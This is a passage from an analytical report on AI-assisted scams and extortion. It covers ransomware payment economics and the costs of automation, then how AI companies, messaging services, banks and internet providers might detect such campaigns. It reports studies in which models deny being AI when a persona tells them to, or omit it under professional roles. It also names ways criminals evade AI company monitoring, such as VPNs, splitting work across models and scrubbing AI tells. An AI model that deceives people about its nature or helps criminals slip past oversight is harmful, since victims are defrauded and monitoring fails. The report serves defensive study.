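Applying the break-even rule requires a realistic payment rate, and the best figures come from ransomware. Coveware helps victims respond to extortion. Nearly 80% of the cases it handled in the third quarter of 2026 that involved only stolen data ended without a payment, according to its report *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). In the previous quarter, 19% of all Coveware's clients paid, the lowest rate it had recorded, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*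 (2026) by Veeam, which owns Coveware.

Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low. Surveys find much higher rates. Sophos (2026) reports that 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (SC Media, 2026) cites the security company Proofpoint's finding that 54% of extorted organisations worldwide pay.

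| Source | Period | Share who paid | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | July–September 2026 | About 20% | Clients facing only data theft |
| Veeam | April–June 2026 | 15% | Coveware clients facing only data theft |
| Veeam | April–June 2026 | 19% | All Coveware clients facing extortion |
| Hinton, citing GuidePoint | July–September 2026 | Just under 21% | 29 clients in negotiations |
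| Chainalysis | 2025 | 28% | Estimate for ransomware victims generally |
| Sophos | 2026 survey | 48% | Organisations with encrypted data |
| SC Media, citing Proofpoint | 2026 survey | 54% | Extorted organisations worldwide |

Some of the difference comes from which victims are counted. Encryption stops a company from working, so its victims have more reason to pay than victims of data theft. Companies that hire a negotiator often get advice against paying. None of these groups represents all victims, and Veeam acknowledges that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample.

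The sources have commercial interests too. Veeam sells backup software, which is more attractive if companies with backups can refuse to pay. Chainalysis benefits when governments think tracing payments works. But payment rates have probably fallen, even if the exact level is uncertain. GuidePoint, another security company, saw its clients' payment rate fall from 50% to just under 21% in a year, and Veeam reports that Coveware's yearly average fell from about 77% to 24% over seven years.

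A drop in the number of payments doesn't necessarily reduce the total paid. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, although attackers claimed 50% more victims. The company expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would put it about level with 2024. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, counted more than $2.1 billion in payments from 2022 to 2024 in reports from financial institutions, including about $1.1 billion in 2023, the peak year.

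The size of a typical payment is much less certain. Coveware's median was $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up from $150,000 in the second, while its average fell from about $1.9 million to $1.0 million. Chainalysis's median for 2025 was $59,556, probably because it can see small payments from victims who never hired a company like Coveware.

According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. If an attacker spends $439 on access and $25 on agents for each attempt, and gives up half of a $59,556 ransom to others, one payment covers about 64 attempts. Attacking large companies was already profitable, so cheap agents matter more to gangs attacking small companies that could pay only a few thousand dollars. GuidePoint expects more attacks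 on victims that were once too small to justify a person's time.

### Costs that agents don't remove

An extorter who contacts strangers needs accounts and phone numbers. Gressel and colleagues found that workers often set up dating and social media profiles using identities that cost $70 to $100. Suppose an identity costs $85 and its account lasts for 100 contacts before the platform closes it. That adds 85 cents per contact to the five cents for conversation in the earlier example and raises the break-even share from 0.003% to 0.06%. A better model would reduce this cost only if it made accounts last longer by behaving more like an ordinary user.

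Laundering has traditionally been another bottleneck. Herley points out that criminals can steal millions of passwords, but to empty bank accounts they must recruit and manage money mules, who move stolen funds through their own accounts. An agent could recruit mules by chat, but it couldn't stop them from keeping the money or talking to the police.

Extorters can now hire professionals to launder their money. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. An advisory from the Senate Banking Committee quotes a description of these networks as offering "laundering-as-a-service". It also cites TRM Labs' estimate that they processed more than $100 billion, over six times Chainalysis's figure. These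 estimates are too far apart to establish the size of the business precisely.

Even so, the $820 million in ransomware payments is only about 1% of the $82 billion, so a shortage of laundering capacity is unlikely to hold ransomware back. If the launderer takes a percentage, *h* rises and falls with *G*, so the extorter keeps some profit at any size of payment. Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small demands. If handling a payment costs $80 regardless of its size, an extorter has little reason to threaten a teenager who can pay only $100, even if the conversation costs nothing.

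Agents also can't make an extorter's promises believable. A victim who pays to keep stolen data private can't confirm that the extorter deleted it. The sample ransom note that Anthropic created from GTG-2002's files offered "deletion verification", but according to Veeam, no payment has ever produced verifiable deletion.

Recent cases have made such promises even less convincing. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police took down the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found data that victims had paid it to delete. In June 2026, data stolen from customers of the software company Klue turned up with a second criminal group after someone had reportedly paid the first. Then leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data from law firms, identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. SC Media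 reports that 22% of British organisations that paid faced further extortion attempts.

Automation could make these promises even less credible, because it lets more newcomers start campaigns, and newcomers have no record of keeping their word. Veeam notes that lone attackers give responders much less history to work from than established groups do.

Encryption avoids part of this problem, since a victim can test a decryption key. Coveware expects that some groups may go back to simpler tactics with more predictable results.

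Extorters also compete with one another. GuidePoint counted a record 112 active ransomware groups in the third quarter of 2026, and *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims for the same period. Coveware thinks companies have grown tired of repeated data thefts from their software suppliers, since the same data is sometimes exposed twice in a year. If every extorter's costs fall, all of them will send more threats, and each threat will probably be less likely to succeed.

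The gang CL0P seems to show this decline. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in CL0P's first mass data-theft campaign, in 2021. GuidePoint had confirmed no payments from the gang's latest campaign, in which it named about 71 victims. Besides competition, another explanation is that CL0P stole mostly engineering files in the latest campaign, which put less regulatory pressure on a company than customers' personal data does. By contrast, the payments that investigators traced to ShinyHunters in 2026 averaged about $600,000 per victim.

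### The case that full automation is near

Under full automation, one person would set up a campaign and then only collect the money. The argument that this is close begins with the fact that agents have already broken into networks, sorted stolen files, built trust over a week, written ransom notes and bargained over prices in tests.

But no known agent has done all of this in one campaign. If an agent completed each of the six steps correctly 90% of the time, it would complete all six only 53% of the time. An extorter could tolerate that if each failure wasted only a few dollars. A failure that destroys the leverage, or sends the ransom to a stranger as JadePuffer's agent probably would have done, costs much more.

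A further premise is that agents could handle negotiations but people still choose to do them. This is plausible for the Aur0ra affiliate, who had only a few, fairly routine negotiations. A gang with four hundred negotiations would have much more reason to automate them.

However, the size of the ransoms is a good reason to keep a person involved. Suppose a human negotiator persuades 20% of victims to pay $400,000. An agent that persuaded only 19% would cost the gang an average of $4,000 per negotiation, probably more than it saved in labour. Gangs will therefore want agents that are nearly as good as their best people, and they can find out whether an agent is that good only by risking real ransoms.

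Supporters of this view can also argue that an organiser can buy whatever agents can't do. Network access costs a few hundred dollars, and a worker from a compound in Sihanoukville told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment website costs a little over $200. Laundering is also for hire, so a campaign may need no employees. But it would still depend on human suppliers, who take a share, can cheat and may lead the police to the organiser.

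Clark, who investigated JadePuffer for Sysdig, told CyberScoop that the skill needed for a full ransomware operation had fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". That seems right for breaking in and locking files, but the JadePuffer case suggests that getting paid still takes skill.

### The case that it is not

The most obvious reason to doubt full automation is that nobody has documented an agent negotiating and collecting a ransom. Agents have been doing most of the work in some break-ins for more than a year, so the lack of a documented case is meaningful, but it is not strong evidence because investigators seldom see negotiations.

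Some of the largest recent payments also went to criminals who put in a lot of human effort. The Silent Ransom Group phoned law-firm staff while posing as IT support, and sometimes walked into offices and persuaded people to let them use a computer. Its ransoms helped push Coveware's average to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026. An agent may soon be able to make the phone calls, but it can't walk into a building. But this shows only that the most profitable extortion needs people. If reaching victims costs almost nothing, criminals could collect as much from a thousand small ones as from one law firm.

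Falling payment rates could drive out human attackers before agents, although a campaign that earns less also justifies less investment in automation. An extorter who spends a week of skilled work on each attempt has to give up if only one victim in a hundred pays. If an agent makes each attempt for $25, a hundred attempts cost $2,500, and one $5,000 ransom covers that twice over, before laundering costs.

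Small, fixed-price threats to individuals are probably closest to full automation. The bluff emails of 2018 and 2019 were almost fully automated without any AI. An organiser using agents would still need accounts that stay open and a cheap way to launder small payments. Gangs that extort companies will probably use human negotiators for longer, because a gang that expects hundreds of thousands of dollars from a negotiation can easily afford to pay one.

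## What monitoring can detect

An organiser who threatens thousands of people needs an AI model, accounts on a messaging service, an internet connection and a way to collect money. The companies that supply these can each notice part of a campaign, but none sees all of it.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Whatever users send to its models, including the instructions behind a persona | Work done on other models, and whether anyone paid |
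| Messaging or dating service | Who contacts whom, how often and from which devices, and the text if it isn't encrypted | Conversations that have moved to another app |
| Internet provider | Where connections come from and how much data they carry | What the data says |
| Bank or cryptocurrency tracer | The size, timing and destination of payments | Why somebody paid |
| Victim | The threat and the demand | Who or what is writing, and how many other people are getting the same messages |

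### Filters that judge one message at a time

Gressel and colleagues tested three tools that developers use to screen text for harmful content: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. The researchers couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write the dialogues. Each of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers also generated tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a dialogue as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

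| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

No tool correctly detected romance-baiting, because every flag in those dialogues fell on a harmless message. OpenAI's tool, for example, classed a remark about rooting for someone's awkwardness as harassment. The tax scams were short, urgent and threatening, so a single message could reveal them, but the early weeks of romance-baiting contain no such message. A question about somebody's day reads the same whether a friend or a swindler sends it, and the intent appears only in how the conversation develops. If a person takes over from the AI before the talk turns to money, a filter on the AI's messages won't cover the incriminating part.

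The choice of tools explains some of this failure. OpenAI's and Google's tools detect things like hate and harassment, not fraud, which is why they also missed every tax scam. The researchers may also have dismissed the mistaken flags too quickly. OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues and only one of the ordinary chats. If the ordinary chats were equally long, even flags raised for the wrong reason would be a useful hint of a scam, but if they were much shorter, the tool simply had fewer chances to make a mistake.

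These results are fairly encouraging for detecting extortion. Llama Guard caught nearly all of the tax scams, which relied on threats, so a suitable filter should recognise most written demands. But by the time a demand is sent, the extorter already has the leverage, and the friendly conversation that persuaded someone to send a photograph would probably have passed the filter.

### Asking whether the other person is an AI

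Asking a chat partner whether it was an AI failed to expose one in a test by Gressel and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the persona from their seven-day experiment, including its instruction to pass as human. They then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each. The models did not disclose that they were AIs in any of the 300 replies.

Newer models are more likely to admit that they are AI, but mostly when nobody has told them to hide it. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected questions from 784 people in 49 countries and asked 17 text models the direct ones. The models were playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent and had no instructions about disclosure. They admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 13% of cases and its newer GPT-5.1 in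 86%, while Google's models were among the least likely to admit it.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the best performers to conceal that they were AI. Disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had disclosed nearly 90% of the time when it had no role to play, now did so less than 5% of the time. A scammer would add such a sentence, so the improvement since early 2025 protects people from careless businesses much more than from criminals.

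Models can also mislead people without being told to. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models asked about their expertise mentioned being an AI more than 99% of the time under neutral instructions, but only 36% of the time when playing professionals such as neurosurgeons. This would help criminals who pose as lawyers or police officers.

The EU's AI Act and a California law require AI systems to identify themselves, but *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that they give little guidance on how to do this in a live conversation. It proposes that developers make a model answer honestly whenever a user directly asks whether it is an AI, either through training or with a classifier that recognises the question and steps in. This could work well on a developer's own servers, but a determined organiser using an open-weight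 model could train the behaviour away or leave the classifier out.

Even a model that always answered honestly about being an AI would help only people who ask. In *RealityTest*, 31% of the questions participants came up with asked this directly. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because it is rude to ask a real match whether they are a robot. An honest answer would also do little for an extortion victim if the stolen files are real.

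### Judging the whole conversation

A detector that keeps track of earlier messages can find patterns across a conversation that single-message filters miss. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes one built from several AI agents. After the first three messages, one agent summarises the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who they seem to be, and sets a threat level. It updates the summary every five messages if nothing looks wrong, and every two if the threat is high. A second agent uses the summary, recent messages and the results of checks on any links or phone numbers to decide whether the conversation is heading towards a scam. The signs include a shifting identity, requests for secrecy, a move to another app, and a change of subject from intimacy to money.

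In a test on 128 scam conversations and 150 harmless ones, the system found 25% of the scams when it judged messages one at a time and 98.4% when it used the conversation-level agents. On 83 real romance frauds, half of which had at least 469 messages, the single-message detector found 7%, a classifier that read only the last six messages found 48%, and the full system found all of them.

A model that read the entire transcript at once did almost as well as the full system, missing two of the 83. The main advantage of the summary is that it reduces the amount of text to process. Rereading a long romance fraud transcript from the beginning every few messages would mean processing about 23 times as much.

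The system wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless conversations, most of which came from public collections of everyday dialogue. The researchers had written 76 harmless conversations to resemble the start of a scam, including genuine wrong-number texts, and the system flagged five of them (6.6%). Nobody has measured its false alarm rate on a real messaging service.

A more serious problem is that the set of romance frauds contains no harmless conversations, and innocent online romances seem to be missing from the other sets too. The system raised the alarm by the sixth message in half of the romance frauds, but a system that flagged every affectionate stranger would have scored just as well. The result therefore doesn't show whether the system can distinguish fraud from innocent romance.

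Monitoring performed worse in other tests. *Beyond Detection* (2026) had models monitor 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones turn by turn and intervene when they detected danger. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in half of the scams, always before the unsafe request, and in only one legitimate conversation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, intervened more often in legitimate conversations (32%) than in scams (24%). Qwen2.5-7B never intervened.

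Stronger models and special training don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), GPT-5 and two Llama models missed many of the messaging scams collected from Reddit, while a model trained specifically to detect fraud raised many false alarms. The researchers asked every model only a simple question about whether the text looked like a scam, which suggests that the system around a model matters a great deal.

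Filters have also improved since Gressel and colleagues' test, though perhaps not at detecting scams. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares filters on conversations that become risky over several turns. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and the newer Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. But this comparison covered risky conversations in general, and it used a small version of Llama Guard. Nobody appears to have repeated the romance-baiting test with Qwen3Guard.

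The best time to intervene is just before the demand. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when a scammer was about to make one. General-purpose models did much worse than smaller ones trained for the task, and even strong models were only moderately good at predicting what the scammer would do next.

Faster schemes leave less time for detection. In Squire's simulated delivery scam, buyers who paid usually did so by the third turn, which would give a system like Adnan and colleagues' only one or two chances to check the conversation. Sexual extortion can also move from greeting to threat very quickly. Conversation-level detection therefore suits romance-baiting best, and detecting extortion will have to rely more on filters that recognise threats.

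### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms when crime is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 10,000 conversations on a messaging service is criminal. A classifier catches 90% of the criminal conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million conversations:

- 100 are criminal, and the classifier catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 are innocent, and the classifier flags 9,999 of them.

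Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, or 0.9%, are correct. Catching every criminal conversation would raise that to 1%, because nearly all the alerts come from innocent people. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 11,000. With the 98.4% detection rate and 2.7% false-alarm rate that Adnan and colleagues measured, about one alert in 275 would be correct.

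The same classifier is far more useful when people choose what to check. If one in ten of the conversations that worried users submit is criminal, 91% of the alerts will be correct. People already use ChatGPT to identify scams in millions of conversations a month, up to three times as often as they use it to run them, according to OpenAI figures reported in MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI can count only the scammers it notices, so the true ratio may be lower. This approach also can't help victims who have no doubts, such as someone in love with the scammer.

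Another way to reduce false alarms is to judge accounts instead of conversations. Suppose an innocent user and a scammer each use one account to chat with 100 strangers. The classifier above would flag about one of the innocent user's conversations and about 90 of the scammer's. A service that acted only on accounts with at least ten flagged conversations would catch practically every such scammer and wrongly accuse fewer than one in ten million such innocent users.

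That last figure assumes that mistakes are independent, which is unrealistic. For example, a recruiter who writes to strangers all day may look suspicious in every conversation for the same reason. Legitimate companies also use AI to talk to thousands of customers at once, so parallel conversations alone aren't proof of wrongdoing. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the same invented life story in dozens of chats, or for a series of friendships that all turn to money or threats after about a week.

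Organisers can make detection harder by spreading conversations across many profiles. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who posed as Ella, spread about a hundred simultaneous chats across dozens of profiles, according to the Associated Press (AP) in *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). Each profile may have had only a few conversations, so a service would have to link the profiles, for example through shared devices or connections, to see the pattern.

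### What AI companies catch

An AI company can sometimes see how a criminal business operates from the way its members use the company's model. In February 2026, OpenAI described a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write status reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and the amount to take in a final payment, which they called the "kill". A few users in the network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

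OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed to estimate that the agency was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It couldn't verify their claims of thousands of dollars a day. Workers may exaggerate their results to supervisors, especially when poor results bring punishment.

Companies often need help finding these operations. The table shows how six cases were discovered, according to Anthropic's August 2025 report and OpenAI's report on the Poipet network.

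| Case | How the company found it |
|---|---|
| GTG-2002's extortion campaign | Its investigators were looking for misuse |
| Telegram bot for romance scammers | An independent researcher provided a lead |
| Scam network in Poipet | WhatsApp provided a lead |
| North Korean remote workers | Public reporting, then intelligence from partners |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | An automated analysis tool |
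| North Korean group that spreads malware | Automated checks on new accounts |

Automated systems found only two of the six cases, though published cases probably understate what such systems do, because an account blocked in its first minute leaves little to write about. In the last case, Anthropic's system immediately banned two of the group's four new accounts, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The group had used internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to it. Checking for such links works well against known criminals but often misses new ones.

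OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since it began public reporting in February 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Some of those networks spread state-backed propaganda, and others ran scams. The number shows that OpenAI is monitoring for misuse, but calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many networks it missed.

Organisers can hide from an AI company in several ways. Of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI, 30 reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI has seen scammers, probably in Cambodia, ask for text without the long dashes that many readers associate with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes criminals who divide their work among several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it.

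Sharing information partly solves this last problem. OpenAI used WhatsApp's lead about the Poipet network to find the ChatGPT accounts behind it, then passed further signs of the network to other companies and the authorities. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a group of accounts in Cambodia and Meta found related activity on its own platform, apparently from a newly established compound.

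Developers could also look for signs of crime in a model's private reasoning. In Squire's study, the AI seller recognised the scam in 472 conversations, but in most of those it refused, warned the buyer or dropped the demand for an advance payment. Squire found such recognition in fewer than a fifth of the conversations where the buyer paid, partly because she couldn't read the encrypted reasoning of OpenAI's models. A monitor that relied on this recognition would miss many of the scams that succeeded.

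None of these methods works on an open-weight model that an organiser runs privately. Someone else would have to notice the campaign through the accounts it uses, the people it contacts or the money it collects.

### Messaging and dating services

Services that carry the conversations can detect patterns that no single victim could notice, such as one device creating fifty profiles. Scammers limit this by moving targets to other services. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they encouraged promising targets to switch to encrypted apps, supposedly for privacy. The dating site then has only the opening messages, and the encrypted service can't read the rest.

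WhatsApp encrypts its users' messages, so Meta has to rely on other evidence, such as how accounts behave and what users report. In August 2025, Meta announced that WhatsApp had banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of the year. One worker may use dozens of accounts, and organisers can replace banned ones, so this figure doesn't measure how much fraud Meta prevented.

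Bans can still hurt scammers, who lose contacts and have to pay for new identities. But a ban doesn't necessarily end a scammer's influence over a victim. After WhatsApp banned fake "investment groups" linked to one Cambodian centre, the scammers made up an excuse for the groups' disappearance, according to OpenAI.

Encryption doesn't prevent detection on the victim's phone, because the phone has to decrypt messages to display them. R Street Institute's *Scams Were Already Awful. Then They Got AI* (2026) describes systems that analyse texts and calls on the phone itself, so nobody else has to read or hear them, and warn the user when the conversation resembles a known scam.

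A good enough detector is hard to fit on a phone. Adnan and colleagues' main system uses a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output, so it needs a powerful server. The two weak models in *Beyond Detection* have seven or eight billion, which is closer to what a phone can handle. Both date from 2024, and newer small models are probably better. But a detector on a phone has access only to the owner's conversations, so it can't detect that someone courting the owner is also courting a hundred other people.

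### Internet providers

Internet providers usually can't read encrypted traffic, but advertising data can show where devices connect and which companies carry the connections. The anti-slavery group IJM obtained commercially available advertising data, which records the location and internet address of individual devices, and shared it with AP. AP analysed 202,013 device connections from four compounds in Myanmar between February 2025 and January 2026. It looked up which company held each address and found that US-registered companies, including AT&T, Oracle, Cogent Communications and DigitalOcean, carried one in five of the connections.

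The same kind of data can show where an operation goes after a raid. IJM found that some devices active at KK Park shortly before the October 2025 raids were active at a new site near Hpakalu in January 2026. At least 13 of the 25 new compounds in Myanmar had used Starlink to get online, despite the company's earlier crackdown.

AP acknowledges that the data covers only devices that share their location, so the one-in-five figure isn't a share of all the compounds' traffic. Some of the devices were running advertising fraud, and AP removed only the cases it knew about. AP also acknowledges that a connection doesn't show whether somebody was messaging a victim, hosting a fake trading site or calling home.

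The companies told AP that they can't see the content their networks carry or what users are doing, and that they respond to valid reports of abuse. That is a reasonable answer for a provider that only carries traffic, but less so for a satellite company, which needs to know roughly where its terminals are. But cutting off a whole compound may also leave trafficked workers without the connection they need to ask for help.

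Location data is useful because scammers work in large groups at known compounds. If agents replaced them, the conversations could come from rented servers in ordinary data centres, and there might be no compound to find.

### Banks and cryptocurrency tracers

Banks can stop a scam payment before the money leaves. R Street Institute says their systems evaluate hundreds of signals within milliseconds and can flag an unusual transfer. But the customer usually makes the payment willingly, from their own phone, to an account they have chosen. The scammer may also have told the customer to keep the relationship secret, which gives them a reason to lie if the bank asks.

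R Street Institute describes the case of Abigail, a California woman who believed she was in a relationship with a man called Steve. She sent him more than $81,000 in cash, money orders, gift cards, Bitcoin and transfers through the payment service Zelle. Because she used so many methods, a single bank would have struggled to see the full amount. She had also sold her home and was preparing to send another $70,000 when her daughter watched a video from Steve and realised it was fake.

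Extortion payments are harder to recognise in some ways. A teenager's $100 payment to a blackmailer looks like any other payment. A company that pays a ransom already knows it is paying an extortionist, so warning it about the recipient is pointless.

Cryptocurrency tracers seldom stop a payment, but the public record of transfers is permanent, so investigators can return to it years later. TRM Labs used that record to trace the scam networks that had bought 007TG's software.

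A ransom payment looks the same whether a person or an AI agent negotiated it, so tracing payments usually reveals nothing about automation. Payments for software are an exception because they show which criminal groups are buying AI tools. A sudden increase in these purchases could be an early sign that scam compounds are replacing workers with AI.

### Victims' reports

Victims write reports in their own words and often leave out details that researchers need. Sun and colleagues started with 177,989 reports sent to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, between February 2024 and November 2025. Only 11,573 (6.5%) contained enough back-and-forth conversation to use. Many of the others were incomplete or described a single message.

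Many victims never report anything. The R Street Institute says nearly half of Americans are reluctant to admit that a cybercriminal has fooled them, and people being blackmailed with intimate images have even more reason to keep quiet.

Criminals also interfere with reporting. In February 2026, OpenAI described a network that offered to recover scam victims' losses for a fee. The network set up at least six fake law firms and produced bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage people from seeking help elsewhere. One website imitated the FBI's complaint centre and sent anyone who clicked to file a complaint to a Telegram chat with an impostor from the network.

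Reports are still valuable because they are much less likely than a classifier's alerts to be false alarms. One report might be a mistake or an act of revenge, but complaints from five unrelated people about the same account are strong evidence. For an automated campaign, reports may be the form of detection that needs the fewest resources, since any of the thousands of people an agent threatens can report it. A service has to make reporting easy and act on the first few complaints quickly enough to help the other targets.

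### Privacy and wrongly blocked users

Better detection usually requires more surveillance. To notice parallel relationships, a service has to record who talks to whom for all its users, the vast majority of whom have done nothing wrong. A government could misuse those records. If the service also stored summaries of users' romantic conversations, anyone who stole them could use them to blackmail those users.

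Adnan and colleagues try to limit this risk by using open-weight models, which a service can run without sending conversations to an AI company. Their system sends an outside search service only things like brand names and contact details, to check whether they are genuine. This keeps one more company from reading users' messages, but users still have to trust whoever runs the detector.

False alarms also harm people. In the illustrative example, blocking every flagged account could cut off nearly 10,000 people for each million conversations. Some would lose touch with friends or customers, and a few might really be in love. The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. A mistaken private warning does little harm, so weak evidence can justify one, although people start to ignore warnings if they see too many. Banning someone or calling the police requires much stronger evidence,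 such as a pattern across many conversations that a person has reviewed.

### Who has to pay for prevention

Companies may not spend much on monitoring when other people bear the losses. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, told AP that "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". He was talking about the United States, where officials have asked technology companies to help cut off scammers but haven't required it.

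The UK, the EU, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules that make companies do more or face financial penalties. The main rules differ in which companies they cover and the penalties they impose.

| Place | Who has duties | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Online platforms, under the Online Safety Act 2023 | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
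| UK | Banks and other payment firms, under reimbursement rules from October 2024 | Repaying a deceived customer up to £85,000 |
| EU | Online platforms, under the Digital Services Act | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Australia | Industries that the government designates, under the Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 | Fines that can exceed A$50 million |
| Singapore | Banks and telecoms companies, under the Shared Responsibility Framework | Repaying losses from certain phishing scams |
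| US | Nobody, under the voluntary approach | Nothing |

The R Street Institute accepts that regulation is essential but argues that governments can't update it often enough to keep up with scammers, while defensive technology can adapt. This is a good argument against laws that prescribe a particular filter, but a much weaker one against reimbursement, which makes companies pay for failures and lets them choose their methods. A British bank that has to repay victims has a reason to improve its detection whenever scammers change their tactics.

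Reimbursement also gives banks a reason to delay or refuse legitimate payments, and it can make some customers less careful. The British scheme misses much organised crime because it doesn't cover cryptocurrency transfers. Large fines for platforms can be slow because a regulator must prove that the company's systems were inadequate, which may take years, whereas banks have to pay for each victim.

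Most of these rules are also designed for cases of deception. Someone who sends money to a fake lover has been deceived, but someone who pays a blackmailer holding real photographs may fully understand the situation, so it is less clear that they would be reimbursed. A bank could therefore have a much stronger financial reason to stop romance-baiting than to stop extortion, even when the same organiser runs both.
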